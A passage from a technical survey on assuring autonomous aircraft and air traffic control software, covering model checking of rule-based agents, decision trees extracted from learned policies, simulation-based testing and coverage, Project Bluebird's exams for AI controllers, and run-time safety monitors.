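Webster and colleagues began with a simple program that reacted to messages from sensors, navigation and air traffic control. The model checker SPIN verified in milliseconds that the program obeyed three Rules of the Air, the two about turning and one that forbids taxiing without permission. They then rewrote the decision-maker, which they call the Executive, as a rational agent. Such an agent has data structures called beliefs, goals and intentions, and plans that specify what to do when a certain event occurs under certain conditions. The new version had 44 plans and also obeyed the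 three rules, but checking a single rule took minutes or hours.

A property of the agent reads like this, where □ means "always" and B means "believes":

□ ( B(object approaching) ⟹ B(direction is right) )

Both halves concern the agent's beliefs. The proof covers an agent that believes the aircraft is turning right, and engineers have to show separately that this belief is correct.

The wording of properties needs as much review as the rules do. In the SPIN version, the left-turn property makes an exception for an approaching object. The printed version for the rational agent does not, but both turning properties still hold. This is possible only if the agent never holds all the relevant beliefs at once. Perhaps the program resolves the conflict before the agent holds them all, as the planted error suggests, but a reviewer would need to rule out the possibility that the model never produces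 the conflict.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues extended the work to 23 properties in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation*. Seven came from the Rules of the Air and fourteen from interviews with experts about airmanship, the things a competent pilot does without a written rule. One of the other two required the Executive to eventually delete each belief about its fuel level. Otherwise it could hold an old figure alongside the current one and approve a route for which it had too little fuel.

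The model checker found a violation of this property after 28 states, in under six minutes. The Executive received its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted it at only two. Webster and colleagues added the missing deletion to one plan. The checker then explored 365 states in just under two hours and found no error. Simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the aircraft had enough fuel in every scenario.

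Some of the properties were weak. Three rules about avoiding other aircraft became one formula: if the Executive believes there is an intruder, it will eventually believe it is in the emergency-avoidance phase. "Eventually" has no deadline, so an Executive that reacted an hour later would satisfy the formula. The direction of the turn and the distance from the intruder depend on a route planner, which Webster and colleagues assume works correctly. A weather property, by contrast, is too strict. The rule forbids starting certain flights when the forecast is bad, but the formula requires an aircraft that has once met bad weather at the ramp to stay there forever.

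Checking a rule that forbids flying within 500 feet of another aircraft required adding positions and speeds to the model. The Executive satisfied the rule when one intruder approached head-on at the same altitude, for every sensor range from about 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps. With the longest range, the smallest separation was 1,129 feet in the model but 820 feet in a detailed flight simulator. The model had allowed the aircraft to change heading instantly. Adding a realistic turn rate reduced the model's figure to 929 feet, still 109 feet more than in the simulator. All these separations were well above 500 feet, but with a smaller margin the model could have been used to prove a separation that the aircraft would not achieve.

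More physical detail can also make a proof less general. If the model contains only an alert that is on or off, the checker can try both values at every moment, which covers everything the sensor might report. Once the model contains positions, the checker covers only the encounters that engineers put into the model.

### A co-pilot written in Soar

Soar is a rule-based architecture in which rules propose actions, the engine selects one, and further rules carry it out. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) used it to write a co-pilot for a simulated tiltrotor aircraft, with the human pilot always making the final decision. In one scenario, tall buildings disturb the GPS signal, and the co-pilot detects that it disagrees with two other position sensors and warns the pilot. In the other, a damaged vehicle blocks the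 landing pad, and the co-pilot proposes alternative sites.

Bhattacharyya had earlier worked with Neogi and others on translating Soar programs for the model checker Uppaal. This time the team built an automatic translator for another checker, nuXmv. They ran 24 queries on the sensor scenario and 26 on the aborted landing, with executions of 6 to 140 steps. They checked, for example, that the throttle never exceeds its maximum of 1.0, and that the aircraft keeps using the same sensor until that sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees to switch.

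Their analysis of the architecture and the program found nine errors: five in the co-pilot's design, two in the requirements for the co-pilot and the pilot, and two in the translation. One design error was a gap like the one in the table above. The program covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, so the throttle went beyond 1.0. In another, the co-pilot recommended switching to a different sensor without checking that this sensor was reliable. That check was in the written requirements but missing from the rules.

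Translation errors are a particular problem because they can invalidate the proofs. One wrongly declared variable made nuXmv "prove" every property that should have failed. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report detecting wrong variable types because nuXmv proved some properties immediately. Applicants would benefit from including a few properties known to be false, because without them, an error that makes the checker confirm everything would look like a successful verification.

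Queries can also be too easy to satisfy. For abnormal situations, Bhattacharyya and colleagues give a query pattern that amounts to "at some future moment, if *p* holds next, then *q*". Such a query is true as soon as *p* fails to hold once, even if *q* never happens. An assurance claim would normally need "always" instead of "at some future moment".

The translator also handles only two levels of priority. nuXmv applies the first case that fits in its list, so when two rules have equal priority, the model applies whichever comes first, while Soar may apply the other. Without a description of the aircraft, nuXmv produced impossible counterexamples, such as an aircraft that stayed on the ground at full throttle. The team added a relationship between throttle and altitude, so the proofs also depend on that assumption. A follow-up, *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in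 Human-Machine Teams*, added faults such as a pilot who responds late.

Translation is laborious where no such tool exists. Ganeriwala and colleagues converted their three toy agents for nuXmv by hand, which they found "tedious and error-prone", and they did not run the automatic verification. They also left out learning and random memory retrieval, which currently limits how far the method applies to Soar or ACT-R agents that change their own rules or recall facts unreliably.

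### Whether the rules are right

Engineers could repair the six avoidance rules quite easily by deleting rules 4 and 6, restricting rule 3 to threats that are not head-on, and adding a right turn for the uncovered case. The rule base would then pass every static check above, and a model checker could confirm that the aircraft always obeys it.

Suppose an intruder aircraft near an aerodrome is converging slowly from the left on an almost parallel path. It is close and not head-on, so rule 3 turns the aircraft left, across the intruder's path. Analysing the rules alone cannot reveal this mistake, because none of them depends on which side the intruder is on. Someone who understands the operational design domain (ODD) has to notice that this fact is missing.

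Experts can also write a rule that is clear but wrong. *Automating UAV Flight Readiness Approval using Goal-Directed Answer Set Programming* (2022) turns a model-flying safety code into logic. The code forbids careless or reckless flying, and the program classifies pilots as careless or reckless if they have a history of violations. A reckless beginner with no violations therefore passes this check, while a careful pilot with one old violation fails it.

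Missing facts cause trouble in the same program because this style of logic programming treats anything it cannot prove as false. If nobody has entered a pilot's violations, the program treats the record as clean. But if nobody has entered whether the pilot used a spotter near a crewed aircraft, the program reports a violation. An omission can therefore be safe or unsafe, depending on whether the rule checks for something good or something bad.

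Knowledge also goes out of date. The Executive's leftover fuel figure, for example, was correct when it arrived. Rule 3 depends on a list of aerodromes, and an aircraft whose list predates a new airfield will apply the wrong rule there, even though the program hasn't changed.

Perception introduces another source of error, because the engine receives a symbol such as "head-on" instead of the image behind it. If "head-on" means within 10 degrees of straight ahead, a measurement error of 0.2 degrees can switch the aircraft from one rule to another. Webster and colleagues mention that an agent might store 541.2 feet as 540. Rounding to the nearest ten feet also turns 496 into 500, which hides a violation of the 500-foot rule. If perception mislabels a head-on threat, the engine will apply the wrong rule, however thoroughly engineers have verified the engine. The model-checking studies of the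 Executive assume accurate sensors.

The source documents do not settle what the right rules are, either. The Rules of the Air are about 15,000 words long, and *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) considers formalising all of them impractical. Some rules depend on ideas such as likelihood or the other pilot's intentions. Pilots must occasionally break a rule to stay safe, and Webster and colleagues extended their agent to do so. If the approaching aircraft starts rolling to its left, their agent also turns left, because turning right would make a collision more likely.

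This change violated the original property, so they wrote a new one for each possible intention and verified those instead. Changing the property was probably correct, but the decision rested on judgement about flying. It also made the agent depend on inferring another pilot's intention from a dropped wing, which is a harder perception task.

Validating the knowledge in a set of rules means comparing it with something outside the program. Engineers can ask experts who did not write the rules to judge sample encounters, compare the rules' advice with incident records, and record a source and review date for each rule. These methods rely on samples, so they can reveal errors but cannot show that none remain.

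### The case for inspectable reasons

Supporters of rational agents argue that the reasons for an agent's decisions are explicit. For example, when the check failed because of the fuel fault, engineers used a log of the Executive's beliefs, goals and intentions at that moment to trace one suspicious belief to a single missing deletion. By contrast, when Katz and colleagues found a violation in an ACAS Xu network, the developers planned to retrain the network, which can change its behaviour anywhere.

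The supporters' second argument compares autonomous systems with human pilots. A pilot has to know the Rules of the Air to get a licence, so Webster and colleagues suggest that proof of the same competence in an autonomous system would be powerful evidence for a regulator. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) calls this analysis "necessary, though not sufficient" for confidence in autonomous aircraft. Examiners can also rely on a licensed pilot to have ordinary eyesight and common sense, which a system does not gain from knowing the rules.

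Critics object that rule-based systems are brittle and do not scale. When no rule applies, the system has no answer, but its engine can detect this and hand control to a simple fallback. A network always produces an answer, but this is a limited advantage because its output in an unfamiliar state may look like any other.

The objection about scale is harder to answer, because the 44 plans cover only one simple flight and checking them against a single rule sometimes took hours. Explanations also become harder to read as they grow, and a pilot with 25 seconds to act cannot use one that lists two hundred rule firings. Symbolic methods seem best suited to decisions with few options and definite rules, such as clearances, checklists and changes of flight phase. Decisions about how hard to turn, and exactly when, depend on continuous quantities that yes-or-no facts describe poorly.

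### Extracting a decision tree from a policy

Some researchers convert the trained network into a decision tree to try to keep the learned policy's performance in a readable form. Each branching point compares one quantity with a threshold, for example "is the intruder less than 20 seconds away?", and each end point, or leaf, contains an action. The program chooses an action by following one path from the top to a leaf.

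The best-known method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama introduced in 2018. It works roughly as follows:

1. Run the neural policy in a simulator and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Fit a tree to these examples.
3. Run the tree in the simulator, and record the action that the neural policy would have taken in each state the tree visits.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat.
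5. Keep the tree that performs best in further tests.

The third step deals with small copying errors that lead the controller into unfamiliar states. Here the expert is a network and the controller flies only in a simulator, so querying the expert again takes little effort and endangers nobody.

VIPER also gives more weight to copying decisions correctly in states where a bad action has a larger penalty. The weight is the difference between the values of the best and worst actions. In the first section's example, the expected penalties were 10 for climbing and 20 for continuing, so the weight is 10. One second before a collision, they were 1,005 and 8,000, so the weight is 6,995, about 700 times as large.

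Other researchers skip the network and search for a good tree directly. According to *SPOT* (2025), this is difficult because the feedback between actions and later states rules out simply fitting a tree to a fixed set of examples, and because finding the best tree is generally NP-hard. *In Search of Trees* notes that existing approaches, including imitation, may not guarantee the tree's quality or size.

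### How large the trees grow

A decision tree tests one quantity at a time, so it represents some policies poorly. Suppose the right action depends on which of two quantities is larger, both between 0 and 1. A person can write this as one rule, but its boundary on a graph is a diagonal, which a tree has to approximate with a staircase. With *k* evenly spaced steps, the tree chooses the wrong action in 1/(4*k*) of the square of possible inputs. Reducing the error to 1% takes 25 steps, and reducing it to 0.1% takes 250.

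Published trees are correspondingly large. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) fits a tree with 50 inputs for each agent, using 100,000 recorded decisions. Each tree has about 1,800 branching points at a maximum depth of 15 and about 4,200 at a maximum depth of 20. In the deeper tree, following one decision takes at most 20 comparisons, but reviewing all 4,201 leaves at a minute each would take 70 hours per agent. Each of those leaves is based on an average of only about 24 recorded decisions.

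*Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (Ringer and Tokic, 2026) argues that a readable policy has to be compact as well as explicit. The method simplifies part of the decision tree, runs the policy again, and accepts the change only if a statistical test shows that performance is not appreciably worse. This is sensible for ordinary performance but risky for rare hazards. If a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points, a branch that prevents one collision in 10,000 encounters is worth an average of one point per encounter. A test that tolerates a loss of two points would allow the method to remove that branch.

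The loss of performance varies too much between tasks to give a single general figure. According to Chen, Milani and colleagues, earlier multi-agent methods sacrificed either performance or computational efficiency, and their method, HYDRAVIPER, tries to reduce this trade-off.

Researchers often report fidelity, the share of test states in which the tree and the network choose the same action. At 99% fidelity, about 45% of 60-second encounters with one decision per second would contain at least one disagreement, if disagreements occurred independently. These disagreements matter if the network controls the aircraft and the tree only explains it, because a proof about the tree doesn't cover states where the two disagree. If the tree controls the aircraft, the proof applies directly.

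### Several aircraft, each with its own tree

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended VIPER from one agent to several. A recent result, in a European project on collaborative air combat, applies tree extraction to multi-agent path finding, in which several vehicles each need a route to a destination without colliding. Underline (2026), a site for conference recordings, lists the work as a workshop paper by Thibault Lahire at AAAI 2026.

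EASN's *European Initiative for Collaborative Air Combat Standardization*, a newsletter item from the project's side, describes the outcome as "auditable rules" for drone swarms and for aircraft flying alongside a crewed leader. It doesn't give the size of the trees or how much performance they lose, so it supports little beyond the claim that extraction is possible for this task.

Even small trees would be hard to check for collision risk, because a collision depends on what two aircraft do together. With the 1,801 leaves of the depth-15 trees above, two agents have about 3.2 million pairs of leaves, and three have 5.8 billion triples. Many of these combinations cannot occur, but an auditor who reads one tree at a time cannot tell which of the rest are dangerous.

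### What the tree inherits from the policy

The extracted rules inherit whatever the training reward left out or got wrong. Some of the trees in *ReShap* (2026) are extreme examples. One neural policy for the video game Ms. Pac-Man chose the same action in all 173,506 recorded decisions, so its tree is a single leaf. This tree is as readable as possible and matches the policy on every recorded state, but it is useless for playing the game.

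Less obvious faults survive in the same way. A decision tree that faithfully reproduced the policy from the first section would have a leaf with the action "continue" for the states where continuing tripled the collision risk. A reviewer could read that leaf but would not see the ratio of penalties that led to it.

This also limits how much a tree helps with traceability. If an engineer wrote a requirement to match each leaf, every line of code would trace to a requirement, but the requirements would only describe what the policy already does, so no check against them could fail. Each leaf needs an independent reason, such as a calculation of collision risk or a rule that pilots already follow. If engineers can supply one for every leaf, they arguably have an ordinary rule-based program whose first draft came from a learned policy.

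Decision trees make it easier to check existing requirements. Each leaf of a single tree covers a box of states with known limits. To check "never descend towards an intruder below", a program can go through the leaves that contain "descend", even if there are thousands, and see whether any of their boxes includes an intruder below. For policies that combine many trees, *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* adapts a method for neural policies. It groups states by which statements from a list are true of them, and uses a solver specialised in trees. Checking a whole encounter still requires a model of the aircraft's motion, and the result depends on that model just as it does for a neural network.

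## What simulation experiments show about learned and symbolic controllers

Engineers who cannot prove how a controller behaves over a whole encounter can still test it in many simulated encounters. For the results to count as certification evidence, they choose encounters from the operational design domain (ODD), run the simulation in closed loop so that each action affects what the controller observes next, and record how each encounter ends. They use these outcomes to estimate the failure rate. They also search for failures deliberately, because the rate does not identify which encounters end badly.

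### Covering the operational design domain

ACAS Xu has seven state variables. Dividing each into ten intervals gives ten million (10⁷) cells, which describe only how an encounter starts. If the intruder can climb, descend or fly level in each ten-second interval for a minute, each cell has 3⁶ = 729 possible continuations, for a total of about 7.3 billion encounters.

EASA wants tests to cover the whole ODD but has not fixed a method for showing it. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, worked one out for VerticalCAS, which advises pilots to climb or descend. They started with this grid:

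| Variable | Range | Intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's height relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine options | 9 |

The grid has 55,296,000 cells. The intruder's vertical speed was unnecessary because all the intruders in the scenarios fly level, and the previous advisory does not describe the geometry of the encounter. Dropping both variables left 192,000 cells. The next step removed height differences too large to close in the time available. At 3,200 feet per minute an aircraft covers 533 feet in ten seconds, so with ten seconds left and a danger zone of 100 feet, only height differences of up to 633 feet matter. The last step removed encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart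 vertically, which left 76,416 cells.

The 1.97 million states recorded in the earlier simulations fell into only 2,001 (2.62%) of the remaining cells. Engineers can build new scenarios from the list of empty cells.

Excluding states in which the aircraft are moving apart is hard to defend in a closed loop, because they can still collide if the controller reverses the manoeuvre. Bak and Tran found an encounter in which the ACAS Xu networks turned an aircraft back into an intruder's path. Leaving the previous advisory out of the definition of a cell is also risky. VerticalCAS has a separate network for each previous advisory, so a cell can count as covered when only one of the nine networks has run there.

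A single data point is enough to cover a cell. Stefani and colleagues acknowledge that coverage shows only that a cell was tested, not that the system behaves correctly in it. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a failure rate below 1% in each cell would take 300 runs without a failure per cell, or 23 million in total.

A grid also requires someone to know the ranges in advance. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the ODD from recorded states. Each one gets a bell-shaped function that equals 1 at that state and falls towards zero with distance. If two records contribute 0.6 and 0.5 at a new state, that state's score is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. A state belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold, which the researchers chose so that at most about 10% of genuine operating states would fall outside.

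The method was tested on a vertical collision-avoidance system with 622,110 recorded states and a horizontal one with 385,925, and each result was compared with the known ODD at a million points. More than 99% of the points the method accepted were inside the known ODD. But it accepted only 59% of the points in the vertical ODD and 46% of those in the horizontal one, because the rest were too far from any recorded state. A simpler method draws the tightest convex shape around the data. When a region was removed from the vertical data, that shape still included 55% of the test points in the gap, compared with 4% for the method being tested.

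Christensen and colleagues point out that their result identifies conditions where data are dense, which are not necessarily safe. A retrained policy may also spend much of its time outside the derived operational design domain (ODD) if the records come from an earlier policy's flights.

### Estimating a rare failure with importance sampling

Random simulation wastes nearly all its runs on encounters in which nothing happens. Importance sampling makes dangerous encounters more frequent and then corrects for having done so:

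1. Write down *p*(*x*), the probability of each encounter *x* in real operation.
2. Choose another distribution, *q*(*x*), in which dangerous encounters are more common.
3. Draw *n* encounters from *q* and run the closed loop on each.
4. Give every failure the weight *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), add up the weights and divide by *n*.

Suppose the intruder abruptly reverses its climb in one encounter in 10,000, and a policy collides in 20% of these encounters and in no others. The true collision rate is then one in 50,000 encounters. An engineer who simulated 10,000 random encounters would expect one reversal and have an 82% chance of seeing no collision.

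If *q* makes half the encounters reversals, the engineer sees about 5,000 reversals and 1,000 collisions. Each collision has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated collision rate is 1,000 × 0.0002/10,000, or one in 50,000, with a sampling error of about 3%. Random simulation would need around 55 million encounters for the same precision.

The estimate can miss a failure that nobody thought of when choosing *q*. Suppose the satellite navigation signal also drops out in one encounter in 50,000 and the policy always collides when it does. That would double the true collision rate. Because half the simulated encounters are now reversals, dropouts appear only half as often as in reality, and there is a 90% chance that 10,000 runs contain none. In that case, the engineer would report half the true rate with an apparent error of 3%.

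The estimate also depends on *p*. If intruders reverse ten times as often as the engineer assumed, the result for reversals is ten times too low, however many encounters the simulator runs. In 2015, Kim and Kochenderfer applied importance sampling to aircraft collision risk. They used an algorithm that chooses *q* by adjusting it step by step towards encounters that ended badly, but people still have to supply *p*.

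### Searching for the most likely failure

Adaptive stress testing tests a controller by using reinforcement learning (RL) to search for a sequence of disturbances, such as intruder manoeuvres, sensor noise and pilot delay, that leads to a collision. At each step, the search program's reward is the logarithm of the probability of the disturbance it picked. It also receives a large penalty if the encounter ends without a collision. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the sequence with the highest total reward is the most probable sequence that leads to a collision.

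Suppose that at each of three steps the intruder continues with probability 0.9, climbs with probability 0.09 or dives with probability 0.01:

| Intruder's manoeuvres | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue, continue, continue | 0.7290 | −0.32 | No |
| Continue, climb, climb | 0.0073 | −4.92 | Yes |
| Dive, continue, continue | 0.0081 | −4.82 | Yes |

With a penalty of 1,000 for missing, the last sequence has the highest total. One very unusual manoeuvre is slightly more likely here than two moderately unusual ones, and an engineer writing scenarios by hand could easily overlook this.

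A computer can try all 27 possible sequences of three steps, but not the roughly 4 × 10²⁸ sequences of sixty steps. The search therefore begins with random disturbances, records which disturbances at the start of a sequence led towards a collision, and uses most of its later runs on sequences that start the same way, while still trying others.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 and applied it to a prototype of ACAS X in encounters with one or several intruders. The method was better than random simulation at finding near mid-air collisions, and the ones it found were more probable. A later version searches for encounters in which one system fails and another does not, which would help a developer compare a retrained policy with the old one.

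The method needs no access to the controller's weights or rules, so engineers can use it on a neural network, a symbolic system or a mixture of the two. It produces a set of failures, not a failure rate, but engineers can use them to choose *q* for importance sampling. If it finds no failures, they have not learned much, because the search may have missed dangerous sequences. Bak and Tran's backward search, by contrast, could prove safety for a restricted range of speeds because it was exhaustive.

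### Differences between training runs

RL training starts from random weights and explores at random, so changing the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, can produce a noticeably different policy. In 2018, Henderson and colleagues trained a simulated running robot ten times with the same algorithm and settings. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the groups' average learning curves differed by more than chance would normally explain.

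A certificate would cover one frozen policy, but developers usually train several and keep the one that tests best, which can make its failure rate look lower than it is. Suppose they train twenty policies from different random seeds, each with a true failure rate of 1%, and test each on 1,000 encounters. On average a policy fails ten times, but there is a 44% chance that at least one fails four times or fewer. The developers would then report a failure rate of 0.4% or lower for a policy no better than the others. They can avoid this by testing the chosen policy again on new encounters.

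Variation between seeds matters more when developers later retrain to correct a fault, because they then need to know how reliably the procedure produces a good policy. One successful run is little evidence of that reliability. In the docking study by Mandal and colleagues, for example, the basic method produced a provable controller in one of 25 attempts.

### Thales's conflict resolver

A learned policy has more time in air traffic control than in collision avoidance. A controller on the ground issues clearances (instructions such as "turn left 20 degrees") to keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically. Thales already sells a conventional program that looks for a new route when two aircraft are in conflict, but it cannot examine every possibility in time, so it may miss a solution.

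Thales trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to help with the search. Aviation Week's *Thales Bets On Hybrid AI For Future Automation* describes the experiment, based on a conference talk by Andrei Purica, a chief data scientist at the company. The network trained for several days on traffic scenarios lasting 20 to 30 minutes. Its score began to improve after 15 million simulated clearances. After 20 million, the network solved 99% of the problems and shortened the average route.

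The 20 million clearances were part of the network's training and included mistakes, so they do not count as 20 million trials under the 3/*n* rule. The evidence is the 99% success rate, but its precision depends on the number of test problems, which Aviation Week does not give. If the network solved 99 out of 100, the true rate could be from about 94.6% to nearly 100%. If it solved 9,900 out of 10,000, the range is 98.8% to 99.2%. Even if the true rate is exactly 99%, a sector with 20 independent conflicts would have an 18% chance of at least one that the network could not solve.

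Purica said that 99% is not enough, and Thales does not let the network decide alone. The network scores the options, for instance by favouring a range of headings, and the conventional program searches the favoured options first. The conventional program validates a solution before the air traffic controller receives it, and the controller can still reject it. Controllers who tried the AI part found it acceptable, sometimes comparable to a novice and sometimes better. Thales uses a similar division of labour on a drone.

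With this arrangement, if the network favours a poor range of headings, the search may take longer or produce a longer route, but the conventional program should still reject an unsafe solution. The safety argument therefore depends mainly on that program and its predictions of where the aircraft will fly, and less on the success rate. Thales expects that such a system might enter service around 2030.

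### Grading agents like trainee controllers

Project Bluebird tests software against criteria written for people. It is a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which provides air traffic control over Britain. The partners built a digital twin, a simulator that uses operational data to reproduce the airspace controlled from London. They use it to develop "agents", programs that issue clearances.

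*Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) adapts the five-month basic course for NATS trainees to test AI agents. An agent can practise on about 30 exercises before taking three half-hour exams that its developers have not seen, set in a fictional sector called Medway. Instructors watch each run and write a report. A separate assessor then uses the reports to give final grades for safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors. The agent needs "satisfactory" in all four to pass. The adapted course leaves out radio communication and human factors such as resilience.

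The exams tested two agents, Hawk and Falcon. Hawk follows a decision tree of rules that its developers wrote after interviewing experts. Falcon searches for good routes with an optimisation algorithm that repeatedly varies a plan and keeps the better versions.

The table shows which competencies the assessor found satisfactory:

| Agent and date of exams | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
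|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hawk, January 2025 | No | No | No | No |
| Hawk, August 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Neither agent passed, although the assessors wrote in their safety comments on both that aircraft never came closer than the minimum separation. Both agents would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only losses of separation.

The assessors failed the agents on safety because they did not always *ensure* separation. NATS teaches controllers to keep aircraft on paths that stay apart even if nobody issues another instruction. For example, when one aircraft has to climb through the level of another that is crossing its path, an agent could clear it to the top and plan to turn it away in time, but it can't give that instruction if the radio fails. A trained controller first clears the climbing aircraft to 1,000 feet below the other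 and gives it the rest of the climb later. The assessor counted six cases in which Hawk had not ensured separation, as well as one unsafe clearance.

Hawk's developers could act on such comments directly. When the first report said that Hawk's plans did not always account for the wider situation, they changed its logic to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance. If the second round of exams used the same exercises, some of the improvement may be specific to them. Developers of a learned policy would have to turn the same comment into a change in the reward and retrain the policy, without being sure what else would change.

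The grades involve judgement, so Carvell and colleagues checked whether instructors agree with each other. At least seven instructors independently marked each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), and they were about as consistent for agents as for trainees. That is far better than chance, but two instructors could still grade the same run differently.

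No RL agent took part, so the study does not compare learned with rule-based agents. The case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a hypothetical RL agent that has passed the exams and begun a supervised trial with live traffic over London. Its opening pages present the trial as a plausible near-future scenario, so it cannot be cited as a result.

### How far the RL agent has come

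Bluebird's published RL work covers much simpler tasks. In *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to guide one or two aircraft through an artificial sector. In the two-aircraft task, both aircraft fly at 30,000 feet and the policy can only turn them, by 10 degrees at a time. A separate policy learned to make a single aircraft climb and descend.

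At first the researchers rewarded the policy when aircraft stayed near the middle of the route and left the sector correctly. It issued an average of 113 instructions per half-hour episode, one every 16 seconds, and often alternated between left and right turns. In a busy sector, that is too many for pilots to follow or for a radio frequency to carry. A penalty for frequent instructions cut the average to 14.5. These came in bursts, such as seven right turns of 10 degrees in a row, so the researchers combined each burst into one command, which reduced the average to 7.2.

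The policy learned avoidance through another 30 million training steps with an added penalty based on how close the aircraft would come on their predicted paths. This penalty is closer to ensuring separation than one for actual losses of separation would be. In one example with aircraft on opposite routes, the policy kept them 18 nautical miles apart. Each average above comes from 100 episodes, and the spread measures how a policy's results vary between scenarios, not how a second training run would turn out.

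### How closely the simulator matches real flights

*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (Pepper, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation that draws on records of more than 20 million flights since 2016. It combines equations for aircraft performance with a statistical model of how real aircraft differ, because a controller does not know each aircraft's weight or how quickly its pilot will respond. A policy trained on perfectly predictable aircraft may learn their exact paths and do badly with real ones.

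This realism slows the simulator down. The twin runs a single sector at about 50 times real time. At that speed, the three billion simulated hours in the earlier example would take a thousand processors almost seven years instead of 125 days.

Pepper and colleagues tested the twin on descending Boeing 737-800s because descent is the hardest phase of flight to model. Its average error in the rate of descent was 566 feet per minute, compared with 1,009 for the industry's standard model. An error of that size lasting a minute would still use up more than half the minimum vertical separation.

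Simulated and real aircraft also differed in how long they took to complete the descent. The share that had finished by a given time differed by up to 15.8 percentage points, and the simulator-gap bound for policies is of no use with a discrepancy that large.

For the exams, the twin has to reproduce the training college's own simulator. Instructors suggested accepting errors of up to 500 feet vertically and 2.5 nautical miles horizontally, which are half the separation standards. Between 92% and 100% of the aircraft met these limits, depending on the exam, and the researchers checked the others by hand. The limits may be adequate for preserving the planned conflicts in an exercise, but they are far too loose for estimating how often aircraft nearly collide. Two aircraft that are each off by half the standard in opposite directions could lose all of their separation.

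*A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (Keane, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) sets out what evidence would support the claim that the twin is accurate and realistic enough for its intended uses. It divides this claim into arguments about the data, the virtual airspace, the predicted flight paths and the agents' use of the twin, each of which relies on the ones before it. Unless the data are checked first, an error in them can look like bad flying. For instance, the operational system sometimes records "descend when ready" as "descend now", which would make a simulated aircraft descend too early. The researchers use radar data to find the pilot's delay and correct the label.

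Keane and colleagues do not yet claim that the twin meets their goal. It cannot simulate holding patterns, and Pepper and colleagues leave radio failures and airspace incursions to future work. A success rate from the twin therefore does not show how an agent would handle any of these situations.

Historical data also have a more basic limit, because they only show how pilots respond to human controllers. For example, no pilot in the records has received a new heading every 16 seconds. When an agent issues clearances that no human controller would, the twin has to extrapolate, so it may be least accurate for the behaviour testers most need to judge.

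### Human controllers also qualify on samples

Trainees at NATS take the same kind of exam as Hawk, and nobody asks for their failure rate. Passing three exercises in a row shows, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is no higher than 63% per exercise. If so small a sample is acceptable for people, demanding billions of simulated hours from software may seem unreasonable.

The exam is only one step towards a licence. Trainees also take written and oral exams, and passing the basic course only admits them to advanced training. Examiners also know enough about people to be almost certain that a trainee who separates three pairs of aircraft properly will manage a similar fourth pair. Testers cannot assume this of a network, as Bak and Tran showed when they found a collision at the point where the angle jumps from −180 to 180 degrees.

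Human controllers are also expected to improve. NATS's *Innovation outside the ops room* (2026) describes a new recruitment test in which applicants control simulated traffic in several short runs. Assessors give feedback between runs and watch how applicants adapt, because controller training depends on learning from mistakes. A frozen policy would repeat a mistake in the next run and in every sector that uses the policy, perhaps on the same day, whereas one person's weakness affects only the sector that person is controlling.

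Examiners can test a frozen policy a million times, with different winds, aircraft weights and pilot delays, which they cannot do with a trainee. For ordinary traffic in a credible simulator, the resulting evidence could be much stronger than anything examiners have about a person. But Pepper and colleagues argue that automated tests alone are not sufficient, because they miss the judgements that trained controllers make about a situation. Hawk's safety grade supports this argument, since it took an instructor to notice that the aircraft had stayed apart without anyone ensuring it.

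## Experiments with a trusted monitor around a learned policy

In run-time assurance, a monitor program does part of an instructor's job during flight. Before an action of the learned policy takes effect, the monitor checks whether the aircraft could still recover afterwards. If not, it substitutes a safe action. Nobody has to prove the policy safe, because the safety case rests on the monitor and a backup controller, both simple enough to certify conventionally.

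The monitor works the same way whatever is inside the policy. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that developers can therefore change the policy without verifying the monitor again. This would help with RL, where retraining makes earlier flights much weaker evidence about the current policy. But Hobbs and colleagues also warn that developers still need some confidence in the policy itself.

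### Switching to a backup while it still works

A monitor that only checks whether the aircraft has broken a limit acts too late. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car going 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall has not hit anything yet, but it cannot brake in time. The monitor has to keep the aircraft within the smaller set of states from which the backup can always recover.

In the switching design, known as the Simplex architecture, each cycle runs like this:

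1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts the state that this action would lead to.
3. From that state, it simulates the backup manoeuvre.
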